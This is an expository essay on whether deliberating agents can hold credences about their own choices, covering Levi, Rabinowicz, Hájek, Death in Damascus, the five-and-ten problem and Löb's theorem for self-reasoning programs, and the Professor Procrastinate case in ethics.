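The figure for red also changes with the prize. If the ticket pays S, she will pay up to S − 2, because it has to make up for the 2 she loses by not having the white. Her implied credence is therefore

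(S − 2) / S,

which is 0.5 for a prize of 4, 0.8 for a prize of 10 and 0.98 for a prize of 100. Her credence in rain would not behave like this. As Spohn points out, all that matters to her is how much she stands to gain. She would buy a ticket on red that costs 6 and pays 9, because she gains 3. She would turn down one that costs 2 and pays 3, although the odds are the same, because she gains only 1.

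Levi also argues that if paying the full value of the prize for the ticket on white showed she was certain that she would have the white, then by the weak thesis she could no longer treat the red as an option. Every rational chooser would likewise have only her best options open to her, so the principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi thinks we should avoid this result by not letting a chooser put odds on her own options.

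### Whether the prices measure her beliefs

Rabinowicz replies that buying a ticket on the white wine is not the same as deciding to have it. If the diner pays 10 for the ticket, she can at best get her money back, and she loses it all if she orders the red. If she has any doubt about what she will order, she should pay less. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve into another lane and accelerate, but who should not accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve.

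Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that the diner controls both parts. While she is deliberating, one of her options is to buy the ticket and have the white, and she has no reason to doubt that she will do this if she chooses it. If she instead considers the ticket on its own, as though the wine were not up to her, she is not deliberating about the wine, and Levi agrees that she can then put whatever odds she likes on it.

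Levi seems to be right about the bets, and Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her own options. Offering the diner a bet that she will have the red makes her more likely to have it. But Rabinowicz thinks she may still have a credence that bets cannot measure, just as a thimbleful of water has a temperature before a hot thermometer changes it.

Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could in principle measure the diner's credence that she will have the red. She is asked to agree to trade a ticket that pays 10 if she has the red, at a price of 3. Someone else will decide whether she buys or sells it, and she has no idea which. If her credence is 0.3, both sides of the bet are worth 0 to her, so she can safely agree. If her credence is 0.5, buying would be worth 2 but selling would be worth −2, and a cautious person would refuse. She accepts only when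 the price matches her credence. Because she doesn't know which side she will be on, the agreement gives her no reason to prefer either wine. Rabinowicz admits that people hardly ever have so little idea which side they will be on.

Jim Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, also thinks that a deliberator's odds are hard to measure but not incoherent. In passages quoted in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019), he argues that she needs them. To see the order as under her control, the diner has to believe that she will have the white if she decides on it, and Joyce thinks she cannot believe this without some credence that she will decide on it. Liu and Price point out, however, that Frank Ramsey thought someone could have a degree of belief in one thing given another without having any definite degree of belief in the other.

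Joyce's better argument describes what deliberating is like. As the diner thinks about the wines, her confidence that she will decide on the white rises when the white seems better and falls when it seems worse. Joyce agrees with Velleman that such beliefs are self-fulfilling. If her confidence didn't affect her decision, adjusting it this way would be wishful thinking.

Levi also complained that Rabinowicz had misstated his weak thesis, which is that the diner should regard each of her options as a serious possibility. Levi thinks Rabinowicz's version is trivially false, because the diner can be certain that she will choose exactly one of her options. A probability of 0 also doesn't always rule something out. If you toss a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads could fail to settle at one half, even though the probability of that is 0.

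His more important correction concerns the strong thesis. He meant that the odds the diner puts on her order should not also serve as her betting rates or help determine what her options are worth, and that without those roles they are "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. He did not mean that it is incoherent for her to put odds on her order. He acknowledged that he had not said explicitly in his earlier papers that his argument depended on equating credences with betting rates, and he did not blame Rabinowicz for missing this.

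After this correction, they disagree mainly about whether the odds are useful. Rabinowicz thinks the odds could save time, because you need not think for long about an option that looks unattractive and that you are very unlikely to choose. This is sensible when there are forty wines on the list, but a diner who does it every week may never find out that she likes one of the wines she dismisses.

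### What she would lose by having no odds

The wine example comes from Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He thinks the strong thesis is false and would do a lot of damage if it were true. Before dinner, the diner might have a credence of 0.5 that she will have the red. According to the thesis, she loses this credence when she starts deliberating and gets a new one when she finishes. But on the usual Bayesian view, people should change their credences only in response to evidence, and opening a wine list is not evidence against anything she believed before.

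Hájek also thinks she can compare how likely she is to choose different options. She is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to have both than to drink a shot of petrol. If she can make these comparisons while she deliberates, he sees no special difficulty in putting numbers on them. He gives the example of someone choosing between jobs at two universities. If one of the deans raises the salary by $10,000, the candidate will naturally think he has become more likely to take that job, even though he hasn't made up his mind.

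The missing credences would also spread to other subjects. Hájek imagines deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't put odds on going to Iraq, he can't put odds on her worrying either. The connection does not have to be perfect. Say there is a 90% chance that she will worry if he goes to Iraq and a 10% chance if he goes to Italy, and he thinks there is a 30% chance overall. Let x be the probability that he goes to Iraq. Then

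0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.3,

so x = 0.25. To avoid putting odds on his own choice, he has to give up the 30%. Spohn had already drawn this consequence and accepted it. On his view, a person can have unconditional probabilities only for events that he takes to be independent of what he does.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps are common and harmless. Before lunch, Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she discovers new evidence, and she spends the afternoon in the garden thinking about it. It would be misleading to say she is still 75% confident, but there is no new figure to give until she comes in for tea, just as an airport arrivals board shows no time while its flaps are turning.

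This is a good answer to the complaint that gaps would be a disaster. But it doesn't show that the diner has a gap, and Liu and Price allow that we could describe Marple as keeping her old credence with a note that it is under review. Some decisions also take much longer than an afternoon. Someone who spends two months choosing between jobs may want to know how likely he is to move, for example to decide whether to renew his lease, and hearing that his credence was being updated would not help him much.

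### Running a marathon and winning a place in one

Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and prediction*, objects that Hájek considers only easy choices. Once you have decided on red wine, you just order it. She borrows a harder example from Marušić, in which someone is thinking of running a marathon but has kept only about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If the runner believes she will stick to her training, she goes against the evidence. If she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run.

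Vavova compares her with another runner, who always keeps her resolutions but has to win a place in the marathon by lottery. Her chance of winning is also 30%. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both women. But the first runner would be mistaken to think about her training the way the second thinks about the draw, because whether she trains is up to her. Vavova thinks the problem is also urgent for women considering careers in philosophy, who know that women hold only an estimated 16.6% of full-time jobs in the field.

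Vavova still allows the first runner a credence about whether she will run. The runner needs to know that she is likely to give up so that she can arrange support, just as a smoker who wants to quit needs to know how hard quitting is. But Vavova thinks "deliberation complicates prediction", because this evidence plays a different role for someone who is deciding. She suggests that the runner might be less confident of failing than her record implies, or might trust the 30% figure less than she would trust the odds in a lottery. She admits that the first suggestion breaks a standard principle that credences should match known chances.

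Both runners can have a credence of 30% that they will run, but the first can improve her chances by finding a friend to train with, whereas the second can do nothing about the draw. The first runner is also mostly predicting later choices, such as whether she will get out of bed to run on a wet morning in February, and Levi never objected to putting odds on those. Vavova has found a real difficulty about resolving to do hard things, but it gives little support to the strong thesis.

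### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price think that many of these disagreements are about what to call a credence. In the 1920s, Ramsey worked out how to measure people's credences from their choices among gambles. If a credence is whatever such choices reveal, the diner can't have one about her own order, because a bet that she'll order the red wine only makes ordering it worth more to her. But suppose she carries a phone that records her orders and calculates a 70% chance that she'll order white. If we count the diner and her phone as one agent, that agent has odds on its own choice, so the strong thesis is false of it, even though the thesis is true of the diner as Ramsey would model her.

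They explain Joyce's disagreement with Levi in a similar way. As the diner leans towards the white, Joyce says she is forming a belief that she will choose it, while Ramsey would say she is forming an intention to choose it. Neither thinks she has inferred this from her past orders. Joyce holds that a deliberating person can ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do, but only for the choice she is making at that moment.

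But Liu and Price think there is something right about the strong thesis. They imagine that you are staying at a bed and breakfast, where each morning the owner asks whether you will have toast and whether you expect to order it tomorrow. Your forecasts keep turning out wrong. After a week she sarcastically asks whether you will have toast, and whether you expect to order toast today. They think the second question just repeats the first, because you can answer it only by deciding whether to have toast. They compare this to being asked whether you believe it is raining, which you answer by considering whether it is raining rather than by investigating your beliefs.

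People usually answer this way, but another answer is possible. If you have ordered toast on six of the last seven mornings, you could truthfully say, "Probably. I usually do." This would annoy the owner, because it answers her second question but not her first, and she still wouldn't know whether to make toast.

### Why the odds do not count in favour of an act

If we let the diner put the chance of white at 70%, she might treat this as a reason to have the white. Joyce agrees that arguing from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this" is always a fallacy. But he thinks she can avoid the fallacy and still assign the odds, as long as the probability of an act does not affect the calculated value of any act. In both evidential and causal decision theory, an act's probability does not count in its favour.

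Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that you perform the act. Suppose the diner worries that white wine will give her a headache. Her credence in having the white is 0.7, and her credence in having the white and getting a headache is 0.07. The probability of a headache given that she has the white is therefore

0.07 / 0.7 = 0.1.

If she became less likely to have the white, so that these figures fell to 0.2 and 0.02, the answer would still be 0.1. Rabinowicz adds that the theory could start from the 0.1 and leave out her credence in having the white. Levi rejects Jeffrey's original version because it requires that credence.

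Causal decision theory uses your credences about how things already stand. These can depend on what you expect to do if someone has predicted your choice. Gallow (2021), in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, gives an example with two boxes, Lefty and Righty, which always contain the same amount of money. A very reliable predictor put $100 in each if she expected you to take Lefty, and $10 in each if she expected you to take Righty. Let p be your credence that you will take Lefty. If we treat the predictor as infallible, each box is worth

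100p + 10(1 − p).

When p is 0.8, each box has an expected value of $82. When p is 0.2, each has an expected value of $28. Becoming more confident that you will take Lefty raises the expected value of both boxes equally, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to prefer either. An evidential decision theorist would take Lefty, because people who take it almost always find $100, but her comparison of $100 with $10 doesn't depend on p.

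### Death in Damascus

In Gallow's example, your credence about what you will do changes how much you expect to get but not which box is better. In other cases, it can also change which act is better. In one such case, Death goes to Damascus or Aleppo, depending on where he has predicted you will be. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced this problem, and Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, retells it with a woman in Damascus called Tereza.

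Let surviving be worth 100 and dying 0, and let p be Tereza's credence that she will go to Aleppo. If she is sure that the prediction is right, p is also her credence that Death will be in Aleppo. For a causal decision theorist, the two cities are then worth

Aleppo: 100(1 − p)

Damascus: 100p.

If p is 0.2, Aleppo is worth 80 and Damascus 20, so she has good reason to flee. But as she becomes more inclined to flee, she also becomes more confident that Death will be in Aleppo. When p reaches 0.7, Aleppo is worth 30 and Damascus 70, so she has good reason to stay. The more likely she thinks she is to go to Aleppo, the worse Aleppo looks, but only because she more strongly expects to find Death there.

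Rabinowicz uses this case to show that act credences can be useful, since they explain why Tereza keeps changing her mind. Without p, she couldn't put odds on where Death will be, and a causal decision theorist couldn't work out the value of going to either city. Levi says that if deliberation rules out prediction, Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He would presumably say the same of this case, but Tereza still has to choose where to spend tomorrow.

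Brian Skyrms proposed a model of how someone like Tereza might deliberate. At every moment, her probability for an act moves up if that act currently looks better and down if it looks worse, and it moves faster when the difference is larger. Here the difference in favour of Aleppo is

100(1 − p) − 100p = 100(1 − 2p).

This is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it, so p always moves towards one half. To see it happen in steps, suppose that Tereza reconsiders every few minutes and changes p by 0.2(1 − 2p) each time. If she starts at 0.2, her credence goes

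0.2 → 0.32 → 0.392 → 0.435 → 0.461 → 0.477

and approaches 0.5. If she starts at 0.9, it falls to 0.74, then 0.644, and approaches 0.5 from above. She must not overreact, though. If she made each change five times as large, she would go from 0.2 to 0.8 and back again for ever. In Skyrms's model she adjusts continuously, which avoids this.

When p is 0.5, both cities are worth 50 and Tereza has no reason to adjust p further. This is a fixed point that attracts nearby predictions, like the ones Demski's robot could learn. But the robot's attracting fixed points specified whether the motor would run. Tereza's stable forecast picks neither city, so in Skyrms's model she finishes deliberating without having decided.

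Just picking a city doesn't solve Tereza's problem, because as soon as she settles on Aleppo, p rises to 1 and she would rather be in Damascus. An ass between two bales of hay, by contrast, has no reason to regret picking the left one. Joyce's version of the model lets Tereza use a chance device to choose, if she has one, but that helps only if Death can't predict the outcome.

Khan considers a version in which fleeing has a small cost. If the journey costs Tereza 10, the two cities are equally good when

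100(1 − p) − 10 = 100p,

so p settles at 0.45 instead of 0.5. An evidential decision theorist would not go through any of this. Whichever city Tereza chooses, she should expect to meet Death there, so she might as well stay in Damascus and save the cost of the journey.

Simon Huttegger has tried to reconcile evidential and causal decision theory by having an evidential decision theorist deliberate in Skyrms's way. As she deliberates, she learns more about her own beliefs and desires, and her choice gives her less and less evidence about the prediction. By the end she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as a causal decision theorist would. Khan shows that this approach doesn't work for Death in Damascus without further, questionable assumptions.

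Liu and Price would allow Levi's side to accept Tereza's changing credences, because Levi's side can treat each one as a record of how far she has got in forming an intention. Whatever we call p, Tereza changes it by comparing her chances of survival in the two cities. If she were only forecasting, and knew that nine out of ten people who meet Death in Damascus flee to Aleppo, she would have started with p at 0.9 and had no reason to change it.

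## A program that can prove which of two sums it will take

Suppose a computer program can take $5 or $10, and all that matters is how much money it gets. It has a complete copy of its own code, so it may be able to prove in advance which sum it will take. A person would take the $10. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why it is surprisingly hard to write a program that reasons about itself and reliably takes the $10. Decision theorists call this the five-and-ten problem.

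### Dividing by zero

To work out how likely white wine was to give her a headache, the diner divided by her credence that she would have the white. If she were certain she would have the red, she would be dividing 0 by 0, which is undefined.

The program has the same trouble once it is certain that it will take the $5. To find the expected value of taking the $10, it needs

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(takes $10 and gets $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0.

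Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is hard to avoid in standard Bayesian theory, which gives every logical truth a probability of 1. If the program's code and situation are fixed, what it will do is a logical truth. Levi might reply that an act the program has ruled out is no longer an option for it, but the $10 is still there to take.

Giving each action at least a small probability makes the division possible, but the answer may still be useless. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will almost certainly choose the worse action, and will choose the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Suppose our program would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged it, and the damage would later cost it $100. Its expected value for taking the $10 is then 10 − 100 = −$90, so it takes the $5. That figure correctly estimates what happens when the program takes the $10, but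 the loss comes from the cosmic ray, and an undamaged program could take the $10 without losing the $100.

### A valid proof that favours the $5

Instead of using probabilities, the program could try to prove what each act would lead to. But in standard logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If a shop is shut on Sunday, the statement "if the shop opens on Sunday, it will sell tigers" is true, and anyone who can prove that the shop is shut can prove that statement too.

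Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "If the program takes $5 it gets x, and if it takes $10 it gets y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. You would expect it to find no such proof, since it gets whatever it takes.

But it does find one, because of a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem concerns proof systems strong enough to describe their own proofs, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a statement is true *provided that the statement is provable*, then it can prove the statement outright. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable":

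□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, even a good proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. Let P be a contradiction. Because P is false, proving "if P is provable, then P is true" amounts to proving that P is not provable, which means that the system is consistent. So by Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

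Now let S be the statement "If the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0." The faulty reasoning runs:

1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then the program, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof of S. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It does not take the $10, so the second half of S is also true, for the same reason that the shop will sell tigers if it opens.
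5. So if S is provable, S is true.
6. The program can work through steps 1 to 5 using its own code, so it can prove that S is true if S is provable.
7. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
8. The program finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

Every step is valid and S is true. Giving the program more computing time does not help, because it needs that time to find the proof.

The LessWrong post *question issue with the 5 10 problem* objects to step 2 on the grounds that, even if a proof of S exists, the program might find some other proof first. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, agrees that arguments of this kind generally require the program to have a good deal of information about its search order. Otherwise it could prove, in the same way, that it will take the $10, and its proof system would contradict itself. But the order hardly matters for the program above, because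 it takes the $5 if it finds any proof in which x is greater than y. It only has to search for long enough.

Another objection in the post is that such a program is rigged, since no proof can lead it to take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" here. If the program instead acts on the first proof it finds in favour of either sum, and checks short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it is easy to prove that the program receives whichever sum it takes.

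But this fix can easily fail. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts as cousin_it, imagines putting a long calculation between taking the $10 and receiving it. The ordinary proof in favour of the $10 has to include the calculation, so it gets much longer. The faulty proof stays about the same length, because it doesn't involve working out what happens after the program takes the $10. A program that starts with short proofs may then find the faulty one first.

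Slepnev also describes a program that gets its proofs from a separate module, which ignores ordinary proofs and looks only for one that favours the $5. The program checks the proof, finds no error and takes the $5. Vladimir Nesov commented that such a module could use proofs to get an agent to do anything. The program accepts only proofs it has checked, unlike Yudkowsky's agent, which shot itself because it believed whatever a stranger told it.

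Self-fulfilling proofs can also be useful. *Math for AI safety* discusses programs that read each other's code and cooperate if they can prove that the other program will. If two such programs could prove that they both cooperate, they would both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, they can therefore prove it, so they do cooperate.

### Why the program has not compared the two sums

Put informally, the faulty proof starts by supposing that I take the $5. Since I always take the larger sum, $5 must be more than the alternative, so I should take it. Nobody reasons like this about real money. As a commenter on the LessWrong post observed, someone who took the $5 would have learned that he doesn't always take the larger sum.

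The program compares 5 with 0, but it derives the 0 from the fact that it will take the $5, not from an estimate of what the $10 is worth. Once it can prove that it will take the $5, it can also prove that taking the $10 yields $0, a million dollars, or anything else. It found a proof that taking the $10 yields $0 and acted on that.

People also know which sum they will take. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that someone asked what would happen if she took the $5 might give an absurd answer, such as "I'd have to be blind!" But she can still see that $5 is less than $10. She knows what she will do because she has compared the sums, whereas the program's comparison depends on what it will do.

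Fallenstein, in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, attributes the problem to the program evaluating an act it will not perform. Suppose the program takes a sum only after proving that doing so yields at least $7. It then takes that sum, so the "if" part of what it proved is true, and the proof can't succeed merely because the program does something else. This program takes the $10. But someone has to choose the minimum, and if it is $3, the program may take the $5. A program that takes the $10 by default, and switches only if it can prove that another act is better, has the original problem again.

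### Preventing the program from predicting itself

Slepnev and Nesov proposed a different repair in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. UDT, or updateless decision theory, chooses a whole policy before taking observations into account. Before comparing payoffs, the program checks whether it can prove that it will *not* perform some act. If it can, it performs that act immediately, a step Slepnev and Nesov call playing chicken with the universe.

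Suppose a program with this rule could prove that taking the $10 yields $0. It can also prove, from the code of its surroundings, that taking the $10 yields $10. Both can't be true if it takes the $10, so it could prove that it won't. But the rule would then make it take the $10, and it would have proved something false. So if its proof system proves only truths, it never finds a proof that taking the $10 yields $0. Having the rule is enough to prevent this, so the program never has to carry it out.

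The chicken rule prevents a program from ruling out any of its options, which is much the same condition that Levi set for the diner.

The rule has drawbacks. Slepnev and Nesov's program needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any given statement has a proof, however long. Benson-Tilsen complains that the program seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge", and it is unclear whether the program would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code.

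He also shows that the order of the program's search can have the same effect. Suppose the program tests possible payoffs one at a time for each sum and records the first one it can prove. If it tests $5 first for taking the $5 and $0 first for taking the $10, it takes the $5. If it tests $10 first for both, it takes the $10, because a proof that it would not take the $10 would lead it to record a payoff of $10 for doing so, and then to take it. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for programs of this kind, testing the highest possible payoff first for every act is the only order that guarantees the best choice. He takes this as some evidence that an agent able to work out every logical consequence of its beliefs may have to cripple its self-knowledge.

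A program that learns from experience can take a random act now and then. Otherwise it might never find out what the $10 is worth, because "untaken actions are not observable", as *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* puts it. Suppose the program plays a thousand rounds and picks at random in 2% of them. Even if it initially predicts that the $10 is worthless, it will take the $10 about ten times and learn otherwise. But if it keeps picking at random at that rate, it will also take the $5 in about 1% of rounds, losing an average of five cents a round.

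The program must not be able to tell when it is about to pick at random. If it could, it might treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. The program can also learn the wrong lesson from a random act. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a security guard whose job interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The guard might steal once, on a whim, and find it profitable, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it. If he stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would recognize this and not hire him.

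### A troll under the bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case in which both repairs fail. An agent can cross a bridge, worth 10, or stay where it is, worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, an outcome worth −10. Dumb reasons include crossing at random and crossing because of the chicken rule.

Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. It then prefers to stay, so if it crosses at all, it does so at random or because of the chicken rule. Either way the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10. So if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is provable, and the agent refuses to cross. It would refuse even if the explosion meant losing only a millionth of a unit, because it treats the explosion as certain, not as a risk. A learning agent might cross safely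 for years, gaining 10 each time, and then discover the proof and stop.

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning could be sane, since an agent that crossed might well have something wrong with it. Demski replied that a chess player working out what would happen after a certain move can't start by assuming that only an insane player would make it. The player might then avoid the move just because it looks insane, even though it looks that way only because the player avoids it.

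This is a good answer, but it doesn't show how to build an agent that reasons the way chess players do. Demski calls the result a catch-22, because dropping the chicken rule makes the faulty proofs about the $10 possible again. He also says trolls like this are not high on his list of concerns, and that the problem may be too hard.

In *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor suggests that when the program considers a different act, it should also consider having different code. If it took the $10, its code would be different, so a proof that its actual code takes the $5 doesn't show what the $10 would be worth. Demski replied that this may require the program to consider a very different world. If our program has taken the better sum in many rounds, a program that would now take the worse one might be in a world with much larger rewards, and our program might copy it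 to try to get those rewards. Taylor agreed that her proposal was not yet well worked out.

### People who defy predictions

If a program following the chicken rule proves that it won't take an action, it takes that action. Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes a rebel named Bob who treats predictions in a similar way. If someone predicts with a probability of at least 50% that he will do something, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. Researchers have a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy, as long as those people don't see the prediction. The researchers decide to show Bob the machine's prediction about him.

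If p is the probability that the machine shows him, the chance that he acts is

f(p) = 1 if p is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

No value of p makes f(p) equal to p, so no prediction the machine can show Bob will be correct. The agent that does whatever it predicts it will do had the opposite problem, because it had too many correct predictions to choose among. Bob can still act without trouble, since he has a rule for responding to whatever he sees. If he tossed a coin when the machine showed him exactly 50%, that prediction would be correct, much as Tereza's credence settled at one half when she was trying to avoid Death.

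Askell identifies three assumptions that cannot all be true: the machine can always predict accurately, Bob can always do the opposite of what it predicts, and the researchers can put the machine and Bob together. The halting problem in computer science has a similar structure. There we give up the first assumption and conclude that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For time travellers who try to kill their own grandfathers, we usually give up the second and say they would fail. In Bob's case, Askell is inclined to accept that some accurate predictions are impossible, and this doesn't trouble her much, since showing him the prediction changes what he does.

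She thinks it more plausible that Bob can't rebel when he is predicting himself. Between forming an intention and acting on it, he may be unable to avoid having an accurate belief about what he is about to do. If he then changes his mind to defy that belief, his prediction will change too.

Joyce's rule that "I am likely to do this" is never a reason to do it also applies to Bob. If he enjoys proving forecasts wrong, a forecast that he will have toast is a reason for him to skip it, and Askell sees nothing fallacious in that. But it is a reason only because he enjoys being contrary. Another man could see the same forecast and have the toast because he was hungry.

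Someone who tells you her predictions may also be able to control you. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if you would go left when told "left" and right when told "right", she can choose where you go by choosing what to tell you. But you can choose whichever policy for responding to her predictions suits you best, and always doing the opposite is only one option.

Taylor has argued that any agent can do what Bob does. If an agent believes "I will take act A", it can make this false by taking act B. If it believes "I will do whatever this calculation tells me to", it can finish the calculation and do something else. So neither statement can be a law that the agent is bound to follow. This doesn't refute determinism, because a law that the agent doesn't know, or can't apply in time, could still fix what it does.

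An agent that knows exactly how it works may still be unable to predict its action in time. Suppose it runs on a computer and tries to predict what it will do at the computer's millionth step. If it simulates the computer on that same computer, the simulation can't finish until after the millionth step, when the agent has already acted. A much faster machine could run a copy and give the agent the answer early. But the agent's behaviour would then depend on that answer, and the machine would have to choose the answer before computing how the agent would respond to it.

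### A prediction in a sealed envelope

None of this prevents someone else from predicting you in secret, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Bob's ability to defy Alice's prediction is no obstacle if she doesn't tell him what it is. She also doesn't need vastly more computing power than he has. A program that takes about n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps, where n is the size of the problem. Aaronson thinks the serious question is whether Alice could ever gather enough information about Bob's brain without destroying it.

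The program with the chicken rule is predictable in the same way. The rule stops it from proving that it will take the $10, but anyone who trusts its proof system can easily work out that it will.

Alice can prove afterwards that she knew what Bob would do. She could write down her prediction, seal it in an envelope and let Bob open it once he has acted. Or she could send him an encrypted version that she can't alter, and give him the key later. Aaronson thinks that if she did this reliably, Bob's view of himself would probably change as much as if he had known her predictions all along. But he would still have to choose each time without knowing her prediction.

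## A reviewer who predicts that he will not write the review

Unlike Bob, who had to choose without knowing what Alice had predicted, Professor Procrastinate knows the prediction about him because he made it himself. An editor has invited him to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, but he knows that if he says yes, he will probably keep putting the review off and never write it, even though nothing would prevent him from writing it. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described his case in 1986, following an earlier example by Holly Smith about a professor asked to comment on a student's paper.

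Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10. Accepting and not writing it is worth −10, because the editor will be left without a review. Declining is worth 0, because the editor will find someone else who is less good. If there is a 20% chance that he would write the review, accepting is worth

(0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × −10) = −6.

He should decline. With these numbers, he should accept only if the chance that he will write the review is above one half. His forecast of himself is useful here in the way a rain forecast is useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

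Suppose he accepts anyway and the book arrives. Writing the review is worth 10 and not writing it is worth −10, so writing is better by 20. This comparison does not use the 20%, so the answer would be the same at 2% or 90%. If he thinks "I probably won't write it, so I won't", he commits the fallacy Joyce described.

The forecast may also depend on what he is inclined to do now. Schwarz imagines a Procrastinate who has to make a phone call but would rather play Farmville. When he is about to call, he trusts himself to do it later, so he goes back to the game. But if he is going to play now, he has no reason to think he will call later, so he had better call now. Like Tereza choosing between Damascus and Aleppo, he finds that whichever option he leans towards makes the other look better.

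### What he would do and what he could do

Philosophers disagree about what Procrastinate ought to do when the invitation comes. Actualists say he ought to decline, because things would actually go better if he declined than if he accepted. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him, which is to accept and then write the review. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree that he could write the review and that he wouldn't. They disagree about whether his obligations depend on the fact that he wouldn't.

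The main objection to possibilism is that it implies Procrastinate should accept the review, even though accepting will lead to the worst result. A friend who knew him well would surely advise him to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman replies that good advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what you say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, you should not tell him to turn right. This may explain what the friend should say, but it helps Procrastinate less, because he is advising himself and would have to believe his own false advice. Possibilists can add that he ought to decline *given* that he won't write the review. He can use that advice, but actualists also tell him to decline.

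The main objection to actualism is that it lets people off too easily. Procrastinate escapes an obligation just because he is unreliable. In a more alarming example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today. Possibilism can also be too lenient. In one example, Andy could play video games tonight and give his spare income to charity tomorrow, so possibilism permits him to play. But he is so apathetic that he will give the money away only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer.

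Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, think Procrastinate ought to decline and also ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but they argue that he can still avoid doing anything wrong. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write it, so it would no longer be true that he ought to decline.

A blog post, *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), objects that this works only if there is a definite fact about what he would do. If all we can say is that he is very unlikely to write the review, that remains true even if he does write it. With the numbers above, accepting was worth −6 at the time, whether or not he went on to write. The post concludes that he simply ought to decline, though it would be good if he accepted and then unexpectedly wrote the review.

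Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, also replace what a person would do with how likely she is to do it, and they think this explains why each side sometimes seems right. In their example, Stella can give Bob two injections that will cure him, but she may not give the second, and the first alone would kill him. Let us say that curing him is worth 10, leaving him ill is worth 0 and killing him is worth −100. If there is a 20% chance that she will give the second injection, giving the first is worth

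(0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × −100) = −78.

She should leave him ill. But if his illness will kill him tomorrow anyway, doing nothing is worth about −99, and she should give him the first injection and hope. Her forecast is the same in both cases, but she has much less to lose by trying in the second.

It also matters why Procrastinate won't write the review. Suppose he is about to accept while secretly intending not to write it, but would write it if he now decided to. It would be odd to tell him to decline because of an intention he can drop now. Securitists, such as the philosopher Douglas Portmore, therefore ask which actions his present intentions can ensure. If he would put off the review whatever he intended today, he should take that into account when deciding whether to accept. This seems right, because it lets him rely on predictions about choices he can't yet settle, but not about the choice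 he is making.

In *Effective altruism's underspecification problem*, Timmerman (2019) accepts possibilism about which acts are right but actualism about how to decide. On this view, Procrastinate can admit that he should be the sort of person who accepts and writes the review, and still decline.

### Sartre's two forms of bad faith

Suppose a friend comes into a lot of money and tells you he will probably gamble it away at the track. You suggest that he save it or repair his house. He agrees that this would be better, but says you missed his point, because he was only predicting what he will do. Stephen White gives this example in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* and sees in it a kind of bad faith, Jean-Paul Sartre's term for self-deception about one's own freedom.

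Hieronymi finds two forms of bad faith in Sartre. In one, a person pretends that a prediction settles what he will do without his deciding. Your friend knows that he will have to choose to go to the track and place the bets, so he can keep pretending only by deceiving himself.

In the other, a person treats a decision he has already made as if it settled the future by itself. Sartre's example is a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. He wants yesterday's resolution to keep him away from the tables today, but it can do so only if he keeps to it.

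Procrastinate could go wrong in two ways. With the book on his desk, he might say that he always knew he wouldn't write the review, as if that settled the matter. Or he might accept the invitation, feel pleased to have decided, and stop thinking about how the review will get written. But if he declines because he knows what he is like, he isn't pretending.

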